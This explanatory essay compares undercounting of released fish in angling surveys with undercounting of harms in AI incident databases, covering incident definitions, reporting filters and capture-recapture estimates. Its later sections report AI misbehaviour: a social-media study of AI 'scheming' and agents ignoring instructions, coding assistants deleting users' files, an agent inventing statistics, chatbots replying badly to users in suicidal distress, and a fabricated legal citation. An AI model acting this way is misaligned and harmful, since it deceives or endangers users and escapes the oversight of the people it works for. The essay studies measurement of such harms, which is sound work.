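Self-selection can also affect a random sample if many people ignore the questionnaire. NOAA Fisheries checked for this in 2013 and 2020 by sending a follow-up to people who had not answered its mail survey. Those who answered the follow-up had fished about as much as those who answered the original survey. The check can't cover people who ignored both requests.

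### Observers on board

An observer on the boat can count released fish without relying on anyone's memory, but observers are expensive and few recreational boats carry them. *First implementation of an independent observer program for the Charter Boat Industry* (Gray and Kennelly, 2016) describes the first such programme on charter boats in New South Wales. Shore anglers and private boats are even harder to cover.

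People may also behave differently when someone is watching, which researchers call the observer effect. A skipper might avoid places with many undersized fish, or a crew might handle fish more gently before letting them go. Either would make the observed trips unrepresentative of the rest.

The best measurement of unrecorded catch comes from commercial fishing. *Quantification of "observer effect"* compares captains' logbooks with observers' records from longline boats in the western North Atlantic. The two broadly agreed for most target species. For less valuable species and unwanted catch, the observers' figures were 1.4 to 5.4 times as high as the captains'.

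This gap is between what captains report and what observers see, so it doesn't prove that anyone fished differently. It most likely exists because captains don't bother to record fish they can't sell. But if they also avoid unwanted species while an observer is aboard, even more fish go unrecorded on other trips than the comparison suggests.

Self-reported discards can be too high as well as too low. Longline captains seem to report too few, while the flounder anglers reported too many. A captain may have little to gain from listing unwanted fish, but an angler may enjoy having caught a lot of them. Applying one fishery's correction factor to another would therefore be a mistake.

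### From one Texas lake to the whole world

Some releases go unrecorded because surveys don't cover them. In *By-catch in a recreational fishery*, McCallum, Worley and colleagues (2013) recorded the fish that anglers discarded at a fishery in north-east Texas, apparently Wright Patman Lake. The discards included nine species, most often gizzard shad and freshwater drum. Four of the species were game fish, but only two of these, channel catfish and hybrid striped bass, made up a large part of the discards. The researchers then projected how many fish would die if anglers elsewhere behaved the same way, and concluded that discards could be an important unmonitored source of deaths.

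That conclusion is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. McCallum described it as a "pretty simple study" that combined projects by four undergraduates with some later data collection. It covers one local fishery, appeared as a preprint, and projected the deaths from observed discards. It is more useful for showing which fish the anglers threw back. Anglers in New Zealand returned snapper mostly because the law required it, whereas the anglers in this study probably discarded shad and drum because they didn't want them. A survey designed around popular game fish could easily miss those species.

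Larger surveys confirm that anglers put back many fish. *Catchwise* estimates that shore anglers in England and Wales kept 5.3 million fish and returned 21.6 million, or 80% of the catch. *A Review of Catch-and-Release Angling Mortality with Implications for No-take Reserves* reports that anglers in the United States released 34% of their saltwater catch in 1981 and 58% in 1999, when they released 193 million fish. NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Recreational Information Program* puts the 2018 catch at 956 million fish, of which anglers released almost 64%, or about 610 million, alive.

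Much of the apparent tripling of American releases in those figures may come from a change of method, because the 1999 figure depends on the telephone survey and the 2018 figure on the original mail survey. The share of fish released is more trustworthy than the total, because an error in the number of trips affects kept and released fish alike and largely cancels out.

Radford, Hyder and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of marine recreational fishing on key fish stocks*, estimated how much fish European anglers removed from each stock. For a country with no data, they multiplied its number of anglers by the catch per angler in a nearby country with similar fishing. They excluded any stock for which more than half the catch was estimated this way, which left 10 of the 20 stocks they examined.

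Anglers' share of total removals ranged from 2% for mackerel in the North Sea and Skagerrak to 43% for pollack in the Celtic Seas and English Channel. It was 26% for cod in the western Baltic. Even at 2%, anglers removed more mackerel than either the Dutch or the Belgian commercial fleet landed.

These estimates are rough. The pollack figure depends heavily on a French survey that may have overestimated the catch. For species with no study of survival, the researchers assumed that every released fish died, which makes the totals too high if any survive. They also assumed a standard error of 20% for every stock, because many national surveys had not published one. That gives a range of about 39% either side of each estimate, or about 2,900 to 6,700 tonnes for the mackerel estimate of 4,820 tonnes.

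The best-known world estimate is even rougher. In 2004, the fisheries scientists Steven Cooke and Ian Cowx extrapolated from Canadian data to estimate that anglers worldwide catch about 47 billion fish a year and keep 36% of them, which would mean about 17 billion kept and 30 billion released. Divided among the 300 million anglers that Tracey and colleagues report, 47 billion fish is about 157 each. American saltwater anglers averaged about 43 a year between 1981 and 1999. Freshwater anglers may catch more, and Cooke and Cowx may have assumed there were more anglers, but such a large gap suggests that the 47 billion is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The 36% is no more reliable, since anglers in countries where people fish mainly for food probably keep much more of their catch than Canadians do.

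## What AI incident databases record and what they miss

Estimates of the world's catch are rough, but they count a clear unit, the individual fish. AI incidents have no natural unit, so the people who run a database have to decide what an incident is before they can count any. Wei and Heim noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that the field had not agreed on a definition by July 2025.

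### Two definitions of an incident

*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) explains why the AI Incident Database uses the word "incident". "Accident" would leave out harm that people cause on purpose, and "hazard" doesn't refer to an event.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system plays a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The system plays a part if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. If a company leaks its employees' data while collecting it to train an AI model, the leak isn't an AI incident when ordinary access controls failed and no AI system contributed.

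An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts its power, that is an incident, but it usually isn't one if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

The OECD defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm as hazards instead.

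The same event can be an incident under one definition and a hazard under the other. Suppose a scammer clones a man's voice and persuades his mother to send money, but a bank clerk stops the transfer. Atherton and McGregor treat this as an incident because someone outside the AI system prevented the loss. Under the OECD's definition it looks like a hazard, unless the mother's distress counts as harm.

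### How a case gets into each database

Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to send in articles they happen to read about incidents, rather than search systematically.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents that the database held in March 2025. They found that a handful of people submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors submitted only one. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database.

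An editor then checks that the article describes a specific event, that an AI system helped cause it, and that the harm went beyond ordinary inconvenience. A chatbot outage counts as an incident only if it had serious consequences, even if thousands of people complain. The editor also searches for an existing entry, because later articles, lawsuits and official inquiries about the same event don't count as new incidents. The 962 incidents had 4,743 reports in total, and one incident had 58.

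The OECD's monitor starts with news articles that a commercial service has grouped by event. As the OECD described the process in 2025, one language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the majority label, so an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. About 1,000 AI-related events a day go through this process, and the monitor keeps between 10 and 30 (the OECD gives both figures).

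Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether to merge it with any of them. The software stops adding articles to an event after four days, so later coverage can become a duplicate entry.

The process changed in November 2024. Earlier entries came from older machine-learning methods, and in 2025 the OECD was still reclassifying them. A rise or fall in the count across that date could therefore be partly due to the change of method, much as estimates of American fishing trips changed when the survey switched from telephone to mail.

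### Incidents, issues and variants

By 2022 the AI Incident Database had a backlog of submissions about risks that had not yet harmed anyone. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, created a separate category for them, called issues. An issue is an alleged harm by an AI system that has not yet occurred or been detected. An example is research showing that slight changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software. If someone altered a real sign and a driverless car went straight through the junction as a result, that would be an incident.

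They also introduced variants, for systems that repeatedly fail in the same way. A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. Editors normally group it with the known incident, but they may create a new incident if grouping would hide something important.

This choice has a large effect on the total. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 people the same bad advice about a medicine, and all of them fall ill. If editors treat the first case as an incident and the rest as variants, the incident count rises by one. Car crashes are more likely to get separate entries. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes in one part of the database alone.

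Sometimes a single entry covers a national scandal. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The database records all of this as incident 101, though editors could have treated each family as a separate incident. Even the single entry is hard to date, because it isn't clear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended.

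An incident total therefore measures neither how many people were harmed nor how badly they suffered. By contrast, the snapper totals in fish and in tonnes each had a clear meaning, even though they gave different impressions of the same deaths.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. In an invented example, a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer she can safely take two medicines together, and the combination makes her ill.

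| Filter | The case continues if | The case stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | She feels ill enough to see a doctor | She feels dizzy for a day and forgets about it |
| Attribution | She tells the doctor what the chatbot advised | The doctor assumes that she misread the label |
| Recording | She saves the chat | The pharmacy deletes it, and the medical notes mention only the medicines |
| Disclosure and reporting | She tells a local journalist | She accepts compensation and agrees to keep quiet |
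| Capture | A volunteer submits the article, or the OECD's software finds it | Neither comes across the article |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition | An editor finds too little evidence that the advice caused the illness |

Suppose each filter lets through 70% of the cases that reach it. Of 1,000 harms like this one, 700 would pass detection, 490 attribution, 343 recording, 240 disclosure, 168 capture and 118 scope. The database would hold about 12% of them.

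The 70% is an illustration, and Mengesha and colleagues don't give a pass rate for any filter. Real filters also may not be independent, because a harm that is likely to pass one may be likely to pass them all. Suppose that half of the 1,000 harms are dramatic and have a 95% chance of passing each filter, while the other half are quiet and have a 45% chance. The average chance is still 70%, but the database would hold about 368 of the dramatic harms and only 4 of the quiet ones. That is 37% of all the harms instead of 12%, so the record would be more complete but much less representative.

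Real cases also do not always reach the filters in this order. A company may log a chat automatically before anyone knows it did harm, and a journalist may be the first person to connect a known injury with an AI system.

### Discarded, unlogged and untraced cases

The filters show where a case dropped out. Finding missing cases also requires knowing what evidence is left, which differs between three kinds of case.

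A discarded case is one that somebody saw but did not report, such as when a customer accepts compensation and keeps quiet. An investigator could ask the witness about it.

A case goes unlogged when nobody makes a record of it or nobody keeps the record. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company's logs may leave out important information and that someone may deliberately destroy them. They conclude that some information would be missing even if the law required companies to report incidents.

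An untraced case is a harm that people know about but have not linked to an AI system. The hospital has a full record of the customer's illness, but the record includes no mention of a chatbot.

Each has a rough counterpart in fishing:

| Missing AI case | Closest match in fishing | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | A fish that an angler releases and no survey records | Many released fish survive, but a discarded case has already done harm. A company also has more reason than an angler to stay silent. |
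| Unlogged | A fish that dies underwater without reaching the boat | Nobody saw the fish die, but several people may have seen the AI harm. |
| Untraced | A fish killed by fishing whose death scientists put down to natural causes | A research survey can still show that the stock has shrunk. Many AI harms don't show up in any total that people track. |

A case can be of more than one kind. If the customer never mentions the chatbot and the pharmacy deletes the chat, her illness is both untraced and unlogged.

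Other cases are missing only from the database. A local newspaper may describe an incident that no volunteer submits, and Richards and colleagues say this happens to nearly all incidents in the media. Such a case is more like a fish landed at a port where nobody was collecting figures that day. The evidence is public and can still be found.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to treat a burn, gets dangerous advice and closes the chat. If she ignores the advice, no harm is missing from the count. Atherton and McGregor usually classify a wrong answer that nobody relies on as an issue or a product error. Counting every such answer as a harm would repeat the mistake of counting every released snapper as dead. If she follows the advice and makes the burn worse, the count should include that harm. The case is discarded if she knows what went wrong and tells nobody, unlogged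 if no copy of the chat survives, and untraced if her doctor hears about the burn but not the chatbot.

The credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes mostly produces untraced cases. Residents know the lender refused them a loan, but not why. A borrower who only pays a slightly higher interest rate, though, may not notice any harm. If the lender deletes its records when it replaces the model, the cases become unlogged too.

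Even a researcher who discovers the pattern might not add to the incident count. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a study that shows a statistical gap between postcodes without identifying particular decisions is classed as an issue, not an incident.

Near misses can easily go unrecorded. A cyclist who swerves out of the way of a driverless car has no injury to treat and no damage to claim for, so she may tell only her friends. Whether leaving out her case makes a count incomplete depends on what is being counted. Her case belongs among the AI Incident Database's incidents and probably among the OECD's hazards, but not in a total of harms. The nearest equivalent in fishing is a fish that slips off the hook unhurt, which would not count toward total removals.

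In the last case, a lawyer files a brief citing a judgment that a chatbot invented, and neither the judge nor the other side notices. Atherton and McGregor count a false citation as an incident once it enters a consequential legal process, such as a court filing, so this one qualifies when the lawyer files it. The case is missed because nobody detected the error. Nobody saw it and kept quiet, so the case wasn't discarded. The court has the brief on file, so it isn't unlogged either, and there is no known harm to trace.

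An unnoticed fake citation in a legal brief is like a fish in an angler's cool box that no interviewer has opened. Anyone with enough time could find it by checking old briefs against a list of real judgments. If the lawyer later discovers the mistake and says nothing, the case becomes like a discarded fish.

### Sudden harms and slow ones

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to do best with harm that is sudden, dramatic and plainly due to AI, especially when the victims speak English and have the means to complain. One of their examples is a fatal driverless car crash that a regulator investigates. They expect databases to do worst with harm that builds up slowly or is spread thinly over many people. Cases of algorithmic bias that emerge through lawsuits fall in between.

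In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI plausibly harmed someone under 18 or put them at credible risk. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database and 141 from AIAAIC, a similar collection. The researchers classified the harm to the individual child in each incident.

Sexualisation and sexual exploitation, much of it through AI-generated images, accounted for 447 incidents, or about a third. Addiction and compulsive use accounted for 79, or 6%. The researchers had a category for desensitisation but recorded no incidents in it.

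Jiao and colleagues rightly warn against concluding from these figures that sexual images harm nearly six times as many children as compulsive use does. A parent can show a fake nude image to a school or the police. In 2023, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo made such images of their classmates, and officials soon investigated. Dependence on a chatbot, however, can grow in private for months without producing any event to report.

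A harm that builds slowly may be recorded only if it ends in a sudden event. One of the study's detailed examples is a 14-year-old who talked to a chatbot persona for several months and then died by suicide. The researchers classified the case by its outcome, as a loss of life. A teenager who was just as dependent on a chatbot but did not die would probably not appear in any of the three collections.

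Jiao and colleagues couldn't show how large the distortion is because they had no separate measure of how often each harm occurs, such as a survey of children. They inferred the bias from how reporting works. Every case reached them through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or technology platform, and none includes a child's own account.

### Whose harms make the news

All three collections rely mainly on English-language sources. Jiao and colleagues did not record where each incident happened, so they can't say which countries are missing, but they expect the record to leave out many children in places with little coverage. Richards and colleagues found that almost all the media reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. A harm can pass the first four filters and still be missed at capture because the only article about it was in Tamil. Some contributors use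 translation software to look for foreign cases, and Atherton and McGregor ask editors to search local outlets when they can.

Contributors' interests also affect what a database records. The AI Incident Database has seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suggest that the focus on police systems may come from the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

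OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's news reports into 14 themes, such as privacy, child safety and cyberattacks. Some themes took a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and others declined. Because journalists' interests change over time, a falling share doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

Well-known companies are easier to identify in incident reports than obscure ones. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Atherton told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, the coverage implicates their owner, Meta, but doesn't say which tool the scammers used. The case passes the attribution filter because the report says AI was involved, but a ranking of developers by number of incidents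 would omit the tool's developer.

### Duplicates, composite stories and unproven claims

Databases also overcount. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Some were duplicates, and others were composite stories, which describe a general pattern, such as chatbots' tendency to respond badly to people in distress, instead of one event. After the researchers removed both, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

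The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three were composite stories, and three described safety tests that had got chatbots to give harmful answers. The database's current rules normally exclude failures that stay within testing. They let editors create overlapping entries, such as one for a disinformation campaign and another for a single fake video within it, if each is useful to someone searching the database.

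A total can also include harms that haven't happened. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the OECD's monitor for American incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024. The monitor had marked 35% of the 600 resulting incidents as future threats. In the arts and entertainment, the figure was 70%. The OECD would presumably now classify most of these threats as hazards, but any total that combines incidents and hazards would still include them.

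Some entries may be false. Atherton and McGregor write that the AI Incident Database records public allegations and does not judge whether each one is true. One entry concerns a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where students allegedly shared AI-generated nude images of their classmates in 2023. Richards and colleagues note that the police investigation struggled because nobody had recovered the images. Some students and staff reportedly saw them, so the allegation may well be true, but the entry counts toward the total whether or not it is. Editors may reclassify or remove an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, but only if someone publishes the correction and an editor sees it.

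Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This seems right for common, private harms such as bad medical advice, but less reliable for rare events that get heavy coverage. Nearly every death caused by a driverless car probably makes the news, and articles about the investigation and trial could create extra entries months later, so the recorded number of deaths could be too high. Duplicates don't reliably make up for missing cases, because journalists tend to return to dramatic harms that were already likely to be recorded.

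## How large the AI undercount is

Nobody seems to have measured what fraction of incidents an AI incident database records. The closest attempt is by Mengesha and colleagues, who wanted to know in how many conversations about suicide or self-harm a chatbot encouraged an American user or failed to discourage them. They searched the two main databases for cases from 2024 and 2025, then used data on chatbot use to estimate the total.

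### Chatbots and self-harm in the databases

The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024, both suicides. Of its 12 matches for 2025, only six concerned individual people. The OECD's 77 matches for 2025 yielded three cases involving four people, apparently because one case was a murder-suicide.

The researchers also had a language model estimate how many harms each entry in the AI Incident Database described. The estimates totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the 2025 harms come from two composite entries, neither of which describes thousands of known victims. One is about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other is about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms.

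A database can supply a minimum number of harms, because the true number can't be lower than the number on record. That only works if the entries count people who were harmed, so six is a much safer minimum for 2025 than 10,014.

### Rebuilding the total from OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users worldwide in December 2025, so the total would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

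Mengesha and colleagues needed a figure for American users of all chatbots, which they calculated as

American chatbot users = ChatGPT users × American share ÷ ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic

In January 2024, this was 140 million × 18% ÷ 75%, or about 34 million users a week. By December 2025 it was about 243 million. Taking 0.15% of each week's users gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

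Finally, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied by the share of conversations in which the chatbot replied badly. They assumed this share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated the model. The result was about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The 60% matters most because it determines the whole of the 2024 total and, if the number of users grew steadily, about four-fifths of the 2025 total. It is also the weakest number in the calculation. The 20% and 8% are close to the results of an OpenAI test, in which the August version of GPT-5 failed to comply with the company's guidelines 23% of the time and the October version 9%. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the tests' error rates don't represent ordinary use.

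Another of OpenAI's results suggests that 60% is too high even for difficult conversations. Clinicians found that the October version gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for most of the earlier period, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% would be an 87% drop. If 8% is right for the October version, a 52% drop implies that about 17% of GPT-4o's answers were undesired, and the 2024 total falls from 2.4 million to about 700,000. This is only a rough check, because software graded one test and clinicians graded the other.

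The share of bad replies in ordinary conversations could be much lower still. If it were 1% throughout, the totals would be 40,000 for 2024 and 120,000 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues assumed their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 8 million for 2025. That range looks too narrow because the most important input comes from tests that OpenAI deliberately made hard.

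A bad reply may also be less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI counts any reply that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines. That may include some replies that neither encourage self-harm nor fail to discourage it. Any two of the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

The number of users also has problems. The count of 243 million Americans a week is close to the 249 million American adults who, according to Mengesha and colleagues, use the internet at all. Some chatbot users are teenagers, but the count probably also includes many people more than once because they use several chatbots.

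The 0.15% could be too low or too high. It covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, whereas Mengesha and colleagues asked about anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It also counts each user at most once a week, however many such conversations that person has. Both would make the estimate too low, but OpenAI acknowledges that software looking for something so rare will produce false alarms. Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others, it would add almost 1,000 false cases.

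### Why four people out of four million is not a reporting fraction

A reporting fraction has to compare recorded cases of one kind of harm with all cases of the same kind. In 2025, the OECD's monitor had cases involving four people who died, killed someone or hurt themselves. The estimate for that year is 4 million conversations in which a chatbot replied badly. These figures don't show that the monitor records one harm in a million, because they count different things.

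In a fishery, the release mortality rate turns the number of released fish into a number of deaths. No known rate turns bad replies into deaths or injuries, and the answer depends entirely on what that rate is:

| If this share of bad replies led to a death or serious injury | Deaths and serious injuries in 2025 | Share that the four recorded people would represent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | 100% |
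| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.1% |

Nothing in the data helps to choose between these rows. The monitor could hold nearly every serious case or almost none of them.

Finding the right rate would be harder than it was for snapper. Maggs and colleagues could put released fish in a net and count how many died. People who talk to a chatbot about suicide are already at greater risk than other users, so some of them would hurt themselves whatever the chatbot replied. To count the harms that bad replies caused, researchers would need to compare these people with similar people who received good replies or never used a chatbot. Some chatbot conversations may also prevent a suicide, and Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract any harm that AI averts.

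The estimate still helps show how much opportunity for harm exists. Even if only 1% of replies were bad, chatbots would have replied badly in 120,000 American conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. Most of these would not qualify for the AI Incident Database, which usually excludes bad answers that nobody relies on. Because they are missing by definition, their absence is little help in estimating how many deaths the database misses.

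### Estimating missing cases from two lists

Biologists have a way to estimate a total without counting everything. Suppose they net 1,000 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Later they net 600 fish and find tags on 300. Half of the second catch has tags, so the 1,000 tagged fish are probably about half of all the fish in the lake, which makes 2,000. The method's name is capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is

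N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

where N is the total, n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of fish in both.

Two incident databases could replace the two catches. If one lists 1,000 incidents, the other lists 600, and 300 appear in both, the estimated total is again 1,000 × 600 ÷ 300 = 2,000. Together the databases hold 1,300 different incidents, so an estimated 700 are in neither.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Incident databases that depend on the news don't meet this condition. An incident covered by dozens of newspapers has a good chance of being on both lists, while one covered by a single local paper may be on neither. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same sources.

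Two databases seem more complete the more they rely on the same news sources. Suppose there are really 2,000 incidents, but shared sources raise the overlap from 300 to 500. The formula then gives 1,000 × 600 ÷ 500 = 1,200. The databases hold 1,100 different incidents between them, so they appear to have missed only 100 when they have missed 900.

When the numbers are small, the result is also very sensitive to how many cases the two sources share. The AI Incident Database had six individual cases of chatbots and self-harm for 2025, and the OECD's monitor had three. The formula would give a total of 6 if all three were among the six, and 18 if only one was.

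### Harms that neither list can catch

Some harms cannot appear in either database because no outlet covers them, just as neither net can catch fish that live too deep in the lake. Suppose journalists cover 1,000 of the 2,000 incidents. One database contains 500 of the covered incidents, the other contains 400, and 200 are in both. The formula gives 500 × 400 ÷ 200 = 1,000, which is the correct number of covered incidents but half the true total. If there were another 100,000 incidents that nobody covered, the answer would still be 1,000.

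Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition are a likely example. Mengesha and colleagues looked for them in the AI Incident Database and in a list from the American Civil Liberties Union, which had 10 documented cases by the end of 2024. They point out that the figures include only cases that reached the courts or the press. If police arrested the wrong man, released him the next day and never told him that software had picked out his face, he wouldn't appear on either list, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal that he was missing.

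Statisticians can partly correct for lists that overlap too much, but they need at least three lists to estimate how much the lists depend on one another. AIAAIC could be the third, but it also relies on English-language reports, so it would help correct the estimate only for incidents that journalists cover.

Aviation has much better records than AI, and the method has failed there too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) combines records from 128 sources into a collection of 279,485 aviation accidents and other occurrences. Kolomiiets originally planned to estimate how many events were still missing by comparing the collection with two worldwide compilations, the Aviation Safety Network and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. But the collection already included both, so the comparison would have measured part of the collection against itself. Kolomiiets dropped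 the estimate and explains that a statistical correction wouldn't have solved the problem. Such a correction can allow for links between separate lists, but it can't make a list independent of a collection that contains it.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are separate, so their problem is less severe. But anyone who merged them and then checked the result against either one would make the mistake that Kolomiiets avoided.

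Researchers using capture-recapture must also decide which entries on the two lists describe the same event. If they fail to match 100 of the 300 shared incidents in the first example, the overlap falls to 200 and the estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000. Even aircraft accidents are sometimes hard to match, although most aircraft have a registration mark. In one of Kolomiiets's test samples, the software had treated two wartime crashes, one in Indiana and the other in Burma, as one accident. Both planes were transports of the same model and air force, and they crashed on the same day with the same number of deaths. AI incidents have nothing like a registration mark, and many reports don't name the AI system.

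### Searching social media instead of the news

A list that doesn't depend on journalists would help with some of these problems. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs built one from posts on X in *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system secretly pursuing goals that its developers or users didn't intend. They also included related behaviour, such as an AI agent openly ignoring an instruction.

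Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, include a word that suggested scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and have either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. Images mattered because people often share screenshots of what an AI system wrote. The researchers then narrowed down the posts in stages:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
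| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after the removal of duplicates | 698 |

The cheap model had instructions to keep any doubtful post, and the stronger one had instructions to choose the lower score when unsure. A score of 5 meant that the post had clear evidence and that scheming or related behaviour was a more likely explanation than an ordinary error.

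The total depends heavily on that cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum of 6 would have left 182. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the scoring on 52 posts and found that the stronger model agreed with the human reviewers' combined verdict slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the scores are sensible, but it doesn't show how many genuine cases the search terms or the cheap model missed.

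The search reached people whom journalists seldom interview, such as programmers whose coding assistants had deleted their files. But it covered only one website, where technology professionals and AI enthusiasts are overrepresented. Someone who sees an AI agent misbehave at work may not be allowed to post the evidence, and many ordinary users wouldn't recognise the behaviour as unusual. Some screenshots may be fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of cases is almost certainly higher than theirs, but say nobody can tell how much higher without access to AI companies' internal data.

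They also report that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of their incidents, but don't give the number. This is good evidence that news-based databases miss most of what users post about misbehaving AI agents, but it isn't a reporting fraction for harm, because the two collections have different entry rules. An agent that wiped a user's whole drive clearly caused harm, but one that invented some statistics and admitted it when the user objected may have caused none. The AI Incident Database would probably leave the second incident out.

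The posts on X are more independent of the OECD's monitor than another news-based list would be, but not fully independent, because journalists find stories on X and are most likely to see the posts that spread most widely. A capture-recapture estimate from the two lists would therefore probably still be too low.

### Hospitals that miss half of the harm

Other fields have measured their reporting fractions directly, by comparing a record with a fuller count of the same events. One clear example is *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). It follows a nationally representative sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and CMS is the agency that runs it.

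Reviewers read the patients' medical records and found 299 events in which medical care had harmed someone. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident-reporting or surveillance systems had captured each event. The hospitals answered for 266 events, of which their systems had definitely captured 94, or 35%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the systems had missed 49%, and the other 16% were unclear. The reporting fraction was therefore between 35% and 51%.

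Of the missed events, 46% went unrecorded because staff saw what happened but didn't think of it as harm, and another 18% because the hospital didn't normally record events of that kind. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions of harm. The hospitals were no more likely to capture serious events than temporary ones.

CMS or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but the hospitals reported five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. With only 15 events, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%, but the legal duty to report clearly did not produce a complete record. Hospitals voluntarily reported another seven events. In all, 12 of the 266 events, or less than 5%, are known to have reached an outside body, not counting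 confidential reports to patient safety organisations.

None of these percentages should be applied to AI. Hospitals keep detailed notes on every patient, so the reviewers could find harm that the staff had overlooked, but someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice at home may leave no comparable record. The hospital figures don't even transfer well from one decade to another. An earlier HHS OIG study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals had captured only 14% of harm events.

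### Drug reactions, air accidents and driverless cars

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects of medicines to national databases. Most of these reports are voluntary, as they are in AI incident databases. Researchers measure how many cases are missing by monitoring a group of patients closely and checking how many of their reactions appear in the database. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites research in which up to 94% of reactions went unreported.

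The same review describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin peel away. Doctors saw 674 cases over six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. A reaction this severe is hard to overlook, so even obvious harms can go unreported. But in an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, 71.6% of cases were reported. Those patients were all at one centre, where staff may have been unusually careful about reporting.

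The same type of harm can therefore have a reporting fraction of 4% in one place and over 70% in another. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that only 5% to 10% of drug reactions are reported, but describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown. It also notes that under-reporting may differ between drugs and between serious and mild reactions.

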